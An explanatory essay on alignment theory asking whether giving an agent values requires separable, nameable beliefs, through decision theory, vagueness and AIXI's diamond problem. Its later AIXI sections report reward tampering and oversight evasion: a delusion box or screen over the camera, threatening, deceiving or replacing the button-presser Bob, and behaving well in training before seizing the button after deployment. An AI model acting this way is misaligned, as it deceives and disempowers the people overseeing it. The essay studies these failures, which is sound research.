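# Does specifying values require an agent whose world model has discrete propositions?

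## What are discrete propositions, and why might values need them?

In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, specifying values means giving an agent a goal in a form it can act on. This is hard even for goals much simpler than human values. Suppose a designer wants an agent to make as many diamonds as it can. Diamond is precisely defined as carbon in which each atom bonds to four other carbon atoms. The agent has a camera and can predict very accurately what it will record after any action, but the designer understands nothing else about how the agent works. The designer could reward the agent for camera images that look like diamonds, but the agent could earn the same reward by putting a screen showing pictures of diamonds in front of the lens. To get real diamonds, the designer has to define the goal in terms of the agent's internal representation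 of diamonds, and it is not obvious that the agent has one.

One view is that the agent's beliefs must consist of separate claims, such as "there is a diamond in the box", so that the designer can find the relevant ones and define the goal in terms of them. The rival view is that a goal can work even if the agent's knowledge isn't divided into such claims.

In this example, the agent's knowledge is its world model, meaning whatever it uses to predict its observations and the results of its actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that the term covers video generators, learned simulators and several other things, and defines it broadly as a learned representation of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Such a model can leave out most of the world, just as a mathematical model of the atmosphere leaves out whatever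 doesn't matter for forecasting the weather.

The theory usually represents a goal as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For the diamond agent, the number would be the amount of diamond in the world. No camera records that amount, so it is a latent variable, a quantity that a model infers and never observes directly. Most of what people care about is also latent. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on what human values are about, gives the example of the happiness of people one will never meet. Even a tree is latent, since the light that reaches the eye does not determine where each of its atoms is.

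Models also differ in their ontology, the set of objects, properties and variables they use to describe the world. One model might describe a room as furniture and another as particles. A designer who thinks in terms of diamonds has to find whatever corresponds to them in the agent's ontology. Researchers call this problem ontology identification.

### Three senses of "proposition"

Philosophers generally take a proposition to be what a sentence expresses. "The earth moves" and "La terra si muove" express the same one, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* points out. Belief and desire are both attitudes towards propositions, but a belief is true if it fits the world, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to fit it. This doesn't settle what has to go on inside a system that believes something. Applied to those internal workings, "discrete proposition"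 can mean three quite different things.

The weakest kind of proposition is an event, a set of possible worlds or histories to which we can assign a probability. For example, the proposition that it will rain tomorrow is the set of all possible worlds in which it rains tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes this as one standard view and explains its best-known problem. True mathematical statements hold in every possible world, so "1 + 1 = 2" and "the cosine of 0 is 1" are the same proposition on this view, which seems absurd. However, the view accommodates knowledge that looks nothing like a sentence. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) mentions a mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings. The map can be right or wrong, and we can describe what would make it right as a set of possible worlds.

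A separable belief is a part of the agent's internal state that one can read, change or use without changing the rest. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that common sense treats human beliefs as separable. Their example is Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and nothing else. The story makes sense, so people must ordinarily think of beliefs as things a person can lose one at a time. Henry needs a lot of background knowledge about cars, keys and refrigerators to hold the belief, but once he has it, he can gain or lose that one belief by itself.

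In the strongest sense, a discrete proposition is a nameable belief, meaning a separable belief whose content a person can state in a sentence. On the common-sense picture, Henry's belief about the keys is nameable because the sentence "the car keys are in the refrigerator" gives its content exactly.

A robot with Henry's problem could have propositions in the sense of events without having them in the sense of separable beliefs. Suppose a household robot has to fetch the keys, and its memory consists of thousands of complete snapshots of how the house might be at this moment, each with a weight. Snapshots with the keys in the refrigerator carry nine tenths of the total weight, so the robot gives that event a probability of 0.9 and looks in the refrigerator first. But no separate part of its memory holds the belief about the keys. The same weights carry its beliefs about whether the back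 door is open and how much milk is left, so an engineer who wanted to make the robot forget only what Henry forgot would find nothing in its memory that concerns the keys alone.

Ordinary maps have some of this character. If someone moves a mountain north on a map, its distance from the coast changes at once, and so does the direction from it to the oasis. But changing "the peak is 15 km north of the river" to "20 km" in a list of sentences alters no other sentence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in comparing the two formats. The same entry notes that someone who knows there are eight planets also believes there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. It is implausible that the person stores each of these beliefs separately.

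Suppose instead that the robot's memory has a single internal dial that sends it to the refrigerator for the keys whenever the reading is high. The dial is a separable belief, because an engineer can turn it down and the robot will stop looking there without changing anything else it does. But if the reading also goes up for coins on a cold window sill and for certain arrangements of cutlery, and no sentence in any human language captures what all these cases share, then the belief is separable but nobody can name it.

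*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives reasons to expect something like that dial in very capable systems, which could come to think in terms of physics or mathematics that no human has worked out. It compares them to a modern physicist who arrives in the year 500 with a load of electronics and tries to explain how they work. The essay considers it unlikely that such systems would drift away from our concepts of dogs and chairs, because there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people already use. This is conjecture, but it suggests that whether an agent's beliefs are nameable could depend on what the beliefs are about.

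### Pointing a goal and auditing a goal

A designer might want an agent to have discrete propositions for two purposes. One is pointing, or getting the agent's goal to be about a chosen thing in the world. The other is auditing, or examining the agent's behaviour or internals to find out what it is trying to achieve.

In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a strawberry to illustrate how hard it is to point an AI at what its designers mean. The AI must get a strawberry onto a pedestal in front of its webcam. To train it, one person places example objects on the pedestal, and another presses a button on seeing a strawberry there. A chain of causes runs from the strawberry farm to the strawberry, then to what the second person sees and judges, and finally to the button. The designers mean the strawberry, but the examples fit "whatever makes that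 person think of a strawberry" just as well, and they fit "whatever gets the button pressed" best of all. If the second person presses the button for a scarf by mistake, only the button theory explains that label. An AI that has learned this theory could make a convincing plastic strawberry, or a small robot that presses the button.

The designers lack a pointer, a rule that picks out what a concept refers to in the world or in another model. A pointer may pick out nothing, as when someone values the happiness of ghosts.

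Auditing starts with an existing agent and tries to describe its goal. Chalmers argues that an auditor needs more than a list of the concepts active in a system. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The auditor must also identify the system's attitude towards the proposition, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. Chalmers sets a low standard for having such states, however. A thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70 meets it, and so does the mouse's map. His argument therefore shows that auditors need propositions in some sense, but leaves open whether each one must be represented in a separate part of the system.

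An auditor may not be able to work out what an agent believes or wants from behaviour alone. Dispositionalists hold that believing something just is being disposed to act, and perhaps to feel, in certain ways. The standard objection is that behaviour depends on beliefs and desires together. Someone who expects rain will take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry, and a person who likes getting wet will leave it at home. Ramsey and colleagues give an example in which Alice wants to send some e-mail and also wants to talk to her research assistant, and she could do either at her office. Common sense allows that only one of these desires caused her to go there, and an auditor could not tell which one from the trip alone.

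Success at one task does not guarantee success at the other. Training might give an agent the right goal without anyone being able to confirm it, and an auditor might identify an agent's goal when nobody knows how to change it.

### Why a goal seems to need identifiable inputs

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives a short version of the case for propositions. A paperclip maximiser's utility function is the number of paperclips in the world, so its model of the world must include paperclips. The full argument has four steps.

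1. A goal is a function, which takes in a description of an outcome and returns a value.
2. A function needs inputs, and the agent's world model has to supply them, because the agent has no other access to the outcomes it is choosing between.
3. The designer must be able to identify those inputs. Otherwise nobody could say which function to install, or recognise the one already there.
4. Inputs that a designer can identify are discrete propositions, or variables from which one can form them, such as "the number of paperclips is 1,000". An agent whose values people can specify must therefore have a model that contains them.

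The argument is a natural one, and *The Pointers Problem* supports it with a comparison. An AI trying to learn human values with no notion of the latent variables they depend on would be like a program trying to imitate grep, a text-search tool, without access to any text. Still, a critic can dispute each step of the argument.

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, an essay on rational preference, argues against the first step. If outcomes are complete physical descriptions of the universe, a utility function has to detect beauty, consciousness and anything else of value from the arrangement of quarks. The essay instead proposes an agent that assigns value directly to events and never evaluates a whole world. Tables and chairs then have the same standing as quarks, since the agent infers all of them from experience. Such an agent has no utility function on worlds, but it still has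 propositions, in the sense of events. A review published with the essay objects that it does not explain what language the agent would use to form its propositions, which is what a designer would most need to know.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that comes close enough to the best possible performance on a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. An outsider can reconstruct this model from the agent's policy, the rule that leads from what it has observed to what it does next. The theorem limits one objection to the second step, that an agent could have only a policy and no world model. The model's guaranteed accuracy improves with the amount of planning the agent can handle. According to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), which extends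 the result to less general agents, the bound on the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the goals' depth, so four times the depth halves it. The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, which leaves no latent variables to find. A model that can be reconstructed from an agent's choices also need not exist as a separate part of the agent, let alone as a set of separate beliefs.

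The second step is also doubtful because the inputs may not belong to the agent's model. If the values are human, their inputs are latent variables in human world models, and the agent's model may have no counterpart to them.

One objection to the third step is that designers might get the right function into an agent without identifying its inputs. They could train the agent on examples and corrections until it behaves well, and let its learning determine what the goal attaches to. The strawberry example shows how this can go wrong, but not that it must. The step is harder to deny for auditing, because the purpose of an audit is for a person to learn what the goal is.

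The fourth step changes the meaning of "identify", since we can sometimes identify something without finding a separate part that corresponds to it. The robot with the snapshots has no separable belief about the keys, but a designer who can read the snapshots could still give it the goal of putting the keys in the refrigerator, by having it favour futures whose snapshots show them there. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a chess program that almost always tries to get its queen out early, although no rule in its code tells it to. An observer can still easily identify that tendency.

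### Three kinds of world model

How much force these objections have depends on what the agent's model is like inside, and three kinds of model give very different pictures.

AIXI is an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards in response to its actions, gives simpler programs more weight, and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Nobody can build it, because it would need unlimited computing power, but it is a standard theoretical model of a perfect predictor. Its world model is the weighted collection of whole programs. A designer knows what the programs' outputs mean, because they are predictions of the camera's signal, but has no general rule for finding which parts of a program's workings represent diamonds.

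A Bayesian network is a probability model drawn as a graph, in which each variable depends directly only on the variables with arrows leading into it. A small one for the diamond agent might have a variable for whether the box contains a diamond, another for whether the lights are on, and a third for what the camera records, with arrows from the diamond and the lights to the camera. The designer can then define the goal using the diamond variable and not the camera variable. The variables look like ready-made propositions, but their names come from whoever drew the graph, and variables that a network learned from data might not have names.

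Neural networks, such as today's language models, consist of simple units joined by numerical weights, which training gradually adjusts to improve the outputs. Programmers don't write a variable for diamonds into the network. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text, and because so much text describes events, actions and their consequences, Zhu suggests that this training may give it an implicit representation of the world. If such a network has beliefs, Chalmers locates the lasting ones in the weights and the ones in use at a given moment in the activations, the pattern of activity that an input produces. Researchers with access to the network can record and change any of these numbers, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent.

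## Does the theory of rational choice need propositions?

The case for propositions starts from the idea that a goal is a function on outcomes. Decision theorists have two standard accounts of what an agent assigns value to, which differ on whether anyone has to describe a complete outcome. Both accounts require propositions in the sense of events, but not separable beliefs, let alone beliefs that a person could name.

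### Savage's theory: value on outcomes

Leonard Savage published the better-known account in 1954. In his theory an act is a function from states of the world to outcomes. Going for a walk without an umbrella, for example, leads to a comfortable walk if the state is dry and a miserable one if it is wet. States are what the agent is unsure about and cannot control, and outcomes are what it cares about. Probability attaches to events, which are sets of states, and utility attaches to outcomes. The expected utility of an act f is

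U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy six axioms, the agent chooses as if it were maximising this quantity. Its preferences then determine a single probability function, and they determine the utilities up to the choice of a zero point and a unit.

An auditor would welcome that result, because choices alone can then reveal both what an agent believes and what it wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that to get it, Savage had to assume outcomes are specific in every respect that matters to the agent. Someone who likes lemonade more on hot days can't treat "I drink lemonade" as an outcome, because its value varies with the state, and must use "I drink lemonade in hot weather" instead. But the theorem also requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes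 to states, including one that yields "I drink lemonade in hot weather" in a state where the weather is cold. The more detailed the outcomes are, the more of these impossible acts the agent has to rank.

Savage's axioms are also plausible only if the agent's choice doesn't affect how likely the states are. A smoker deciding whether to quit can't use "I live to eighty" as a state, since smoking makes it less likely. The smoker has to use some other state, such as how their body would react to smoke.

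Savage's requirement that outcomes be complete causes the most trouble for someone specifying values. "There is a diamond in the box" is not a Savage outcome if the designer also cares whether the agent stole the diamond or hurt anyone to get it. A description that includes everything that could matter to the designer may be close to a full history of the world.

### Jeffrey's theory: value on events

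The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed the alternative in 1965, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved its main theorem. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, probability and value attach to the same things, namely events. Rain is an event, and so is the agent's taking an umbrella. An act is simply an event that the agent can bring about. Jeffrey called the value of an event its desirability, and calculated it as

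V(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) · V(A and Sᵢ).

Here S₁, S₂ and so on are mutually exclusive possibilities that together cover every way A could come true, and P(Sᵢ | A) is the probability of Sᵢ given A.

Suppose the diamond agent can run a press that sometimes turns carbon into diamond. If it runs the press, there is a 0.5 chance of a diamond, worth 10, a 0.3 chance of useless graphite, worth 0, and a 0.2 chance that the press breaks, worth −20. The desirability of running the press is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × (−20) = 1. If the agent leaves the press off, there is still a 0.01 chance that it breaks, and otherwise nothing happens, so the desirability is −0.2 and the agent should run the press. The chance of a breakage depends on what the agent does, which the formula accounts for by using probabilities conditional on the act.

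Nothing in this calculation is an ultimate outcome. The 10 for a diamond could itself be an average over a 0.4 chance of a large stone worth 16 and a 0.6 chance of a small one worth 6, and one could divide each of those again. Bolker's theorem assumes that the agent can always divide an event further, if only by how a tossed coin would land. The theory's characteristic axiom, averaging, is that when two events exclude each other, the value of "one or the other" can't be higher than both or lower than both.

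Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, argue that Jeffrey's theory suits an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent needs beliefs about itself, including what it will do, and the theory treats these like any other beliefs. It also lets the agent leave out whatever it considers impossible. Savage's theory would make the agent rank an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't, even if the agent found the connection absurd.

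The drawback is that an agent's preferences no longer determine its beliefs. Suppose an auditor knows how an agent ranks a parcel arriving early, on time or late, and every "either-or" combination of these. The following two descriptions of the agent both fit that ranking.

| Event | Probability (first description) | Value (first description) | Probability (second description) | Value (second description) |
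|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.30 | 10 | 0.45 | 10 |
| On time | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Late | 0.40 | −7.5 | 0.25 | −18 |

Both descriptions rank everything on the list the same way. For example, "early or on time" is worse than "early" and better than "on time", and "early or late" is exactly as good as "on time". Yet in the first description the agent thinks the parcel is more likely to be late than early, and in the second it thinks the opposite and minds lateness much more. *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997), a doctoral dissertation on Jeffrey's theory, interprets this as a formal version of the familiar problem that what people do never fully settles what they believe and want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists can make the description unique by adding conditions on which events the agent considers more likely,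 or by including conditional propositions among the things it ranks. An auditor who adds conditions on beliefs needs evidence of those beliefs beyond the agent's preferences.

### Doing without complete worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski builds on Jeffrey's theory to propose that agents value events rather than whole worlds. On this account, a world is an event so specific that it settles everything. Such events need not exist, since it may always be possible to add more detail. If there are none, a function that assigns a utility to each world has nothing to apply to, but the agent can still compare the events it can think about.

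Demski also argues that some reasonable preferences are easy to act on but impossible to compute as a function of complete histories. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if it presses a button on any day, and −10 if it never does. A complete history is then an endless string of zeros, except for a 1 on the day of the press, if there is one. A program can calculate the utility by searching for the 1, but if the string is all zeros, the search never ends and the program never gives an answer.

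An agent that assigns value to events can skip this search, because it only needs a probability that it will ever press the button. Suppose it starts with probability 1/2 for never pressing, 1/4 for pressing on the first day, 1/8 for the second, and so on. Its prospects are then worth 0. After one day without a press, the probability that it ever presses falls to 1/3 and the value of its prospects to about −3.3. After two days, they fall to 1/5 and −6. These values are easy to calculate, and pressing immediately is worth 10, so the agent does that.

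In a review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Vanessa Kosoy argues that the example is too convenient. Suppose instead that someone picks a random computer program at the start, and the button is pressed on the day the program halts, if it ever does. Simulating this day by day is easy, but no algorithm can compute the probability that the button is ever pressed. So assigning values to events instead of worlds doesn't guarantee that the agent can compute the values it needs. Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utilities. Demski later separated three claims: beliefs can attach to events, values can too, and uncomputable utilities then look less strange. The dispute over computability doesn't undermine the first two.

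This lets a designer start from the goal "there is a diamond in the box" rather than from an arrangement of particles. However, the number the designer attaches to an event depends on beliefs as well as values. Suppose the press in the earlier example has a 0.25 chance of a hidden crack. Running a sound press is worth 6 and running a cracked one is worth −14, which average to the 1 calculated earlier. If the agent discovers a crack, the desirability of running the press drops from 1 to −14, although nobody's values have changed. In general, when an agent learns that E is true, the new value of A is the old value of "A and E". Setting only the value of "the press runs" therefore does not determine what the agent should want once it knows more. Savage's theory separates values from beliefs, because learning changes the probabilities of states but not the utilities of outcomes.

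Coherence is also a weak safeguard. Demski's preferred version of the theory replaces Jeffrey's axioms with the looser requirement that nobody can easily exploit the agent's expectations through a series of bets. An agent could meet this requirement and still give its designer good reason to complain. If delay has some real benefit, the agent might put off pressing the button forever while always expecting to press it eventually.

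### Events without separate beliefs

Both theories require a collection of events that is closed under "and", "or" and "not". This requirement applies to how a theorist describes the agent. It can't require the agent to store each event separately, because there are too many. Ten yes-or-no questions distinguish 1,024 possible situations, and every set of situations is an event, so there are 2 to the power of 1,024 events, a number with 309 digits. Savage's and Bolker's theorems also show only that an agent with certain preferences behaves as if it had probabilities and values, not how its internal workings produce that behaviour.

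The household robot with the weighted snapshots satisfies the theory even though it has no separate belief about the keys. It finds the desirability of "the keys are in the refrigerator" by taking the weighted average value of the snapshots in which they are there. AIXI has events too, because its weighted programs assign probabilities to sets of possible histories of observations and rewards. Whether any of those events concerns diamonds, and not just pictures of them, is a further question.

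Any agent that assigns probabilities therefore has all the propositions that rational choice requires. But the designer still has to identify which of the agent's events is the one about diamonds, and neither theory includes a method for doing so.

### Sentences that are only partly true

Some critics of Bayesian epistemology, the view that ideal reasoners assign probabilities to propositions and update them on evidence, think that even events are the wrong starting point. They argue that a proposition is supposed to be either true or false, but most of what people say is neither. In a common example, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, is told that there is, and can't find it because it is in the cells of an eggplant. The answer was true, but in a sense that was no use to the questioner. Similarly, "the shop is 500 metres away" may be roughly true but not exactly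 true.

The critics' larger claim is that good reasoning uses whole models. People have a feel for how liquids flow or how a friend will react that they could never write out as a list of sentences. Reasoning from separate sentences can also go wrong. It is mostly true that the Earth is a sphere, and exactly true that all points on a sphere's surface are equally far from its centre. Together these imply that all points on the Earth's surface are equally far from its centre, which is false, because the Earth has mountains. The critics think we should instead assess the spherical model as a whole, as excellent for astronomy and useless for choosing where to ski.

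Defenders of the Bayesian picture agree that models matter more than isolated sentences, but deny that this counts against propositions, because a proposition gets its meaning and its probability inside a model. On their view, the error in "500 metres" is measured in metres, not in degrees of falsehood. Likewise, "Every point on the Earth's surface is between 6,346 and 6,396 km from the centre" is true, mountains included. In the eggplant example, the listener's model can contain a latent variable for what the questioner meant by "water", and the context makes "something to drink" far more likely than "H₂O anywhere".

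The critics answer that there may be no fact about what the speaker meant. Suppose a friend predicts that humanity will be extinct in a hundred years. Does it count as extinction if people have uploaded their minds to computers, or engineered themselves into a new species? The friend may never have considered these cases, and their answer might depend on how the cases are described.

The defenders accept this and say that a latent variable can remain uncertain even when the agent knows every physical fact. They compare it to temperature in a simple statistical model of a gas, where temperature sets how widely the particles' speeds vary. Someone who knew the exact velocity of every particle could still only estimate the temperature. The estimate would be uncertain by about 3% with 600 particles and about 0.3% with 60,000, but it would never be exact. Even with nothing left to observe, the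 variable would still be useful for prediction.

A later version of the objection relies less on degrees of truth and more on the claim that vagueness and uncertainty differ. It includes the concession that most formal theories of degrees of truth are of little use. Uncertainty obeys the laws of probability. If someone expresses the vagueness of "the Earth is a sphere" by giving it a probability of at least 0.8, and is certain of the geometry, they must also give a probability of at least 0.8 to the absurd conclusion about mountains.

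This is a good objection to putting a single probability on the sentence, but it doesn't defeat the latent-variable approach. The latent variable can be the sense of "sphere" being used. In the loose sense, the Earth is a sphere, but spheres can be bumpy, so the geometry needn't hold. In the strict sense, the geometry holds, but the Earth isn't a sphere. The premises aren't both true in either sense, so the conclusion gets no support. The drawback is that somebody has to supply the list of senses.

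Degrees of truth also have a more limited defence. People often agree that if Jeff is bald then Sid certainly is, without agreeing on how little hair makes a man bald. Degrees of truth record this ordering, and each context can set its own threshold. They also help with the sentence "this sentence is false", which can't consistently be true or false but can be true to degree 1/2, since its falsity then has the same degree. This matters for an agent that reasons about the truth of its own beliefs in the language it thinks in. But a single scale can't express the difference between drinking water and water in a vegetable, which is a difference of kind.

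The claim about whole models is a stronger objection to separable beliefs than to events. A program that predicts the world is a string of bits, and "bit 37 is a 1" is a definite proposition that means almost nothing by itself. At the other extreme, each part of a model could correspond to its own claim about reality. The critics fall between these extremes, because in most useful models one can point to some part, such as the temperature variable in a weather model, and say that reality is approximately like that. A designer specifying a goal needs such a part for whatever the goal is about, but not for everything in the model.

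### What happens to "nobody suffers"

Vagueness matters more for values than for shops and spheres, since terms such as "suffering", "freedom" and "harm" have many borderline cases. Suppose a designer wants an agent to ensure that nobody suffers, and the agent considers three possible worlds. In the first, nobody is in any pain, and "nobody suffers" is true. In the second, some people have mild headaches, and it is half true. In the third, some people are in agony, and it is false.

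Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, shows how to extend probability to such sentences. The agent's credence in a sentence is its expected degree of truth, which is the average of the sentence's truth values across worlds, weighted by the probability of each world. If the three worlds have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the credence in "nobody suffers" is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.45.

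Telling the agent to maximize this number would be a mistake. A world that certainly contains mild headaches scores 0.5, and so does a coin toss between a painless world and a world of agony, but almost anyone would prefer the headaches. To avoid this problem, the designer would have to choose degrees of truth that reflect how bad each kind of suffering is, and those degrees would then serve as a utility function.

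The word "nobody" raises a further problem, because the logical rule we use to evaluate it determines how we weigh many small harms against one large one. Suppose "this person isn't suffering" is true to degree 0.99 for each of a thousand people. One common rule gives a universal claim the truth value of its worst case, so "nobody suffers" is also true to degree 0.99. Under this rule, it makes no difference whether one person is in agony or a million are. Another rule multiplies the values, which gives about 0.00004, and enough trivial discomforts can then make the sentence as false as a single case of torture does.

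Williams also generalises Jeffrey's formula by weighting each world in proportion to how true the sentence is there. If the three worlds are worth 10, 4 and −50, the desirability of "nobody suffers" is about 6.7. Decision theory is therefore still possible with vague sentences, but some familiar rules fail. In this example, the probability of "nobody suffers" given that nobody suffers is about 0.72 rather than 1. The averaging axiom can also fail in logics where "A or not A" is true of a borderline case although neither "A" nor "not A" is. This version also begins by assigning values to whole worlds, which Demski hoped to avoid, and derives the vague sentence's value from them.

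The latent-variable approach keeps the ordinary laws of probability. If there is an even chance that "suffering" includes mild headaches, "nobody suffers" again has a probability of 0.45 and a desirability of about 6.7, but its probability given itself is 1. An agent built this way can learn more about what people mean by asking them and watching how they use the word. But if the defenders are right that some uncertainty would remain after every possible observation, no evidence can correct the agent's remaining weights on the different senses of "suffering". The agent will keep acting on a particular compromise between those senses, and whoever set its starting probabilities will have chosen part of its goal.

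## Can an agent that predicts with whole programs be given a goal about the world?

AIXI has propositions only in the weakest sense, as events, yet it can learn to predict any environment that a computer could simulate. But its design doesn't divide its knowledge into separable beliefs, let alone nameable ones, and this causes trouble for a designer who wants it to make diamonds.

### How AIXI predicts and chooses

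AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles, numbered from 1 to some large final cycle m. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ, such as moving a limb. It then receives an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a reward rₖ, which is a number. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for choosing actions in one line, which is easier to read in two parts:

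W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · W

U is a universal computer, which can run any program, and U(q, a₁…aₘ) is the string of observations and rewards that program q outputs when it receives those actions. ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and each extra bit halves a program's weight. W is the total weight of the programs that output exactly the given history. In the second line, each Σ runs over everything the agent might observe in a cycle, and each max picks the best action at that point. They alternate because the agent will see the result of each action before it chooses the next. "Arg max" returns the best action rather than its value.

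Suppose AIXI is in its last cycle and can pull a left or a right lever. Only two programs fit everything it has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The shorter program outputs a reward of 1 for the left lever and 0 for the right, and the longer one outputs 0 for the left and 5 for the right. The expected reward is 0.8 for the left lever and 1 for the right, so AIXI pulls the right one. If there were another cycle, AIXI would drop whichever program predicted the reward wrongly, which is the only way it learns.

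*From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI by definition earns the highest expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with these weights, but that nobody can compute it. One reason, given in *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020), is that no general method can determine whether a program will halt. A finite version, AIXI-tl, considers only programs shorter than l bits that run within time t. It is computable in principle but still far too slow to use.

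*Ontology identification*, a tutorial on the diamond problem, describes an AIXI hypothesis as any machine with one input tape and two output tapes. The input encodes an action, and the agent treats the outputs as predictions of its sense data and its reward. The machine may do any amount of computation in between, but the agent never interprets it. Hutter writes that any ontology "is implicit in these programs". He also writes that logical deduction is not part of AIXI's architecture, although AIXI might learn to reason logically if that helped it collect reward.

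An agent that pursues reward only needs to predict its observations and rewards. Hutter describes an approximation of AIXI that learned to play Pacman, noughts and crosses and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. The reward signal measured how well it was doing, so nobody had to find the part of its model that represented Pacman's ghosts. AIXI's goal is easy to audit because it is written in the formula, but an auditor can't easily find out what AIXI expects to happen in the world beyond its own observations and rewards.

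### Looking for diamonds inside a program

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers how to make AIXI-tl maximise diamonds instead of reward. To isolate the difficulty, it gives the agent unlimited computing power and a precisely defined goal. AIXI-tl's formula gets the rewards from each program's output, but no program has to output a number of diamonds, so we cannot simply replace the sum of rewards with the number of diamonds that will exist.

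The best predictors presumably contain some representation of the agent's surroundings, and one might even model the world accurately down to the atom. The designer would still not know what format the model uses or where in the program's memory to look. Arbital concludes that no general rule leads from an arbitrary predicting program to a statement about diamonds.

Suppose one program keeps a table of objects, in which a 6 in the third column means the object is made of carbon. Another program stores the brightness of every point in the room, and a 6 means the point is dark. Both might predict the camera's images equally well. A diamond counter written for the table would produce nonsense if applied to the brightness values. AIXI-tl considers every program below its limits, so the counter would have to work for formats nobody has thought of. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the designer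 doesn't know what to tell the agent to compute.

Arbital also gives the extreme example of a program that simulates a large universe, finds a superintelligent civilisation that evolves there, and gives that civilisation a reason to predict the bits that AIXI's camera will produce. If the civilisation did this well, the program would be a good predictor. To get a number of diamonds from the program, the utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation, and decode its members' thoughts to find a concept like "diamond". Even then, it could get the number only if they had already worked out how many diamonds there are in AIXI's world.

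The example shows that no simple rule covers every program, but it doesn't show that the exceptions would dominate AIXI's predictions. A designer could settle for a rule that works for the programs with the most weight. However, the agent finds out which programs those are only as it learns, and it weights them by length, not by how easily people can read them.

An engineer could at least read the household robot's snapshots, but the designer of AIXI-tl has no way to read its hypotheses. A procedure that reliably computed the number of diamonds would be enough to define the goal, even if it was complicated and had to examine a program's entire memory at once. The diamond argument therefore supports the claim that designers must be able to identify a goal's inputs, but not the further claim that each input must be a separable belief.

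### Rewarding what the designer can read

A designer could use the programs' outputs, since their meaning is known, and reward AIXI-tl for pictures of diamonds, but the agent might then put a screen showing diamonds in front of the lens. According to Arbital, the agent would build a second machine to take over its webcam. The general form of this trick is a delusion box, a device that alters an agent's observations before they reach it. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* describes a result by Ring and Orseau that reward-driven agents will choose to use one.

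Having a person hand out the reward doesn't solve the problem. *Save the princess a tale of AIXI and utility* describes an agent that gets a reward whenever a man called Bob presses a button. The agent could earn the reward by doing what Bob wants, but also by threatening him, deceiving him or having him replaced by someone more compliant. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that such an agent might behave well throughout training and take control of the button only after deployment.

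A reader of the princess essay objects that cheating can be possible without being likely. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not have blackmailed its programmers however powerful it was, because it could only move chess pieces. The objection is right about agents with a narrow range of actions, but an agent that can rearrange matter into diamonds can probably also tamper with its own camera.

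*Embedded Agency* describes a partial remedy. The agent uses its current scoring function to evaluate each plan's expected outcome, instead of trying to get a high score out of a scoring device. A plan to tamper with the function is then scored by the untampered version, so the tampering doesn't raise the plan's score. This removes the agent's motive to interfere with the scoring. But if the function scores camera images, the agent still gains by interfering with the camera.

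### Utilities over whole histories

A designer could go further and score everything the agent ever does and sees. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, generalise AIXI so that it no longer needs a reward. Their agent has a utility function u on interaction histories, which are sequences of actions and observations. It follows the policy π with the highest expected utility,

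V(π) = ∫ u dP,

where P is the probability distribution over histories that results from following π in AIXI's weighted mixture of environments. The sum of rewards is one possible choice of u. Another would give a high utility to surprising observations, which would make the agent explore.

Some utility functions have no best policy. Suppose an agent gets utility 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, and 0 if it never presses it. Whenever the agent presses, it would have done better to wait one more step, so no policy is best. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists whenever u is continuous, which means that a long enough initial part of any history determines the history's utility as closely as one likes. The button example violates this condition, because after a million steps without a press the utility could still turn out to be 0 or almost 1. Demski's button, which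 gives 10 if the agent ever presses it and −10 otherwise, also violates the condition, but pressing it immediately is a best policy. Continuity is therefore sufficient for a best policy but not necessary.

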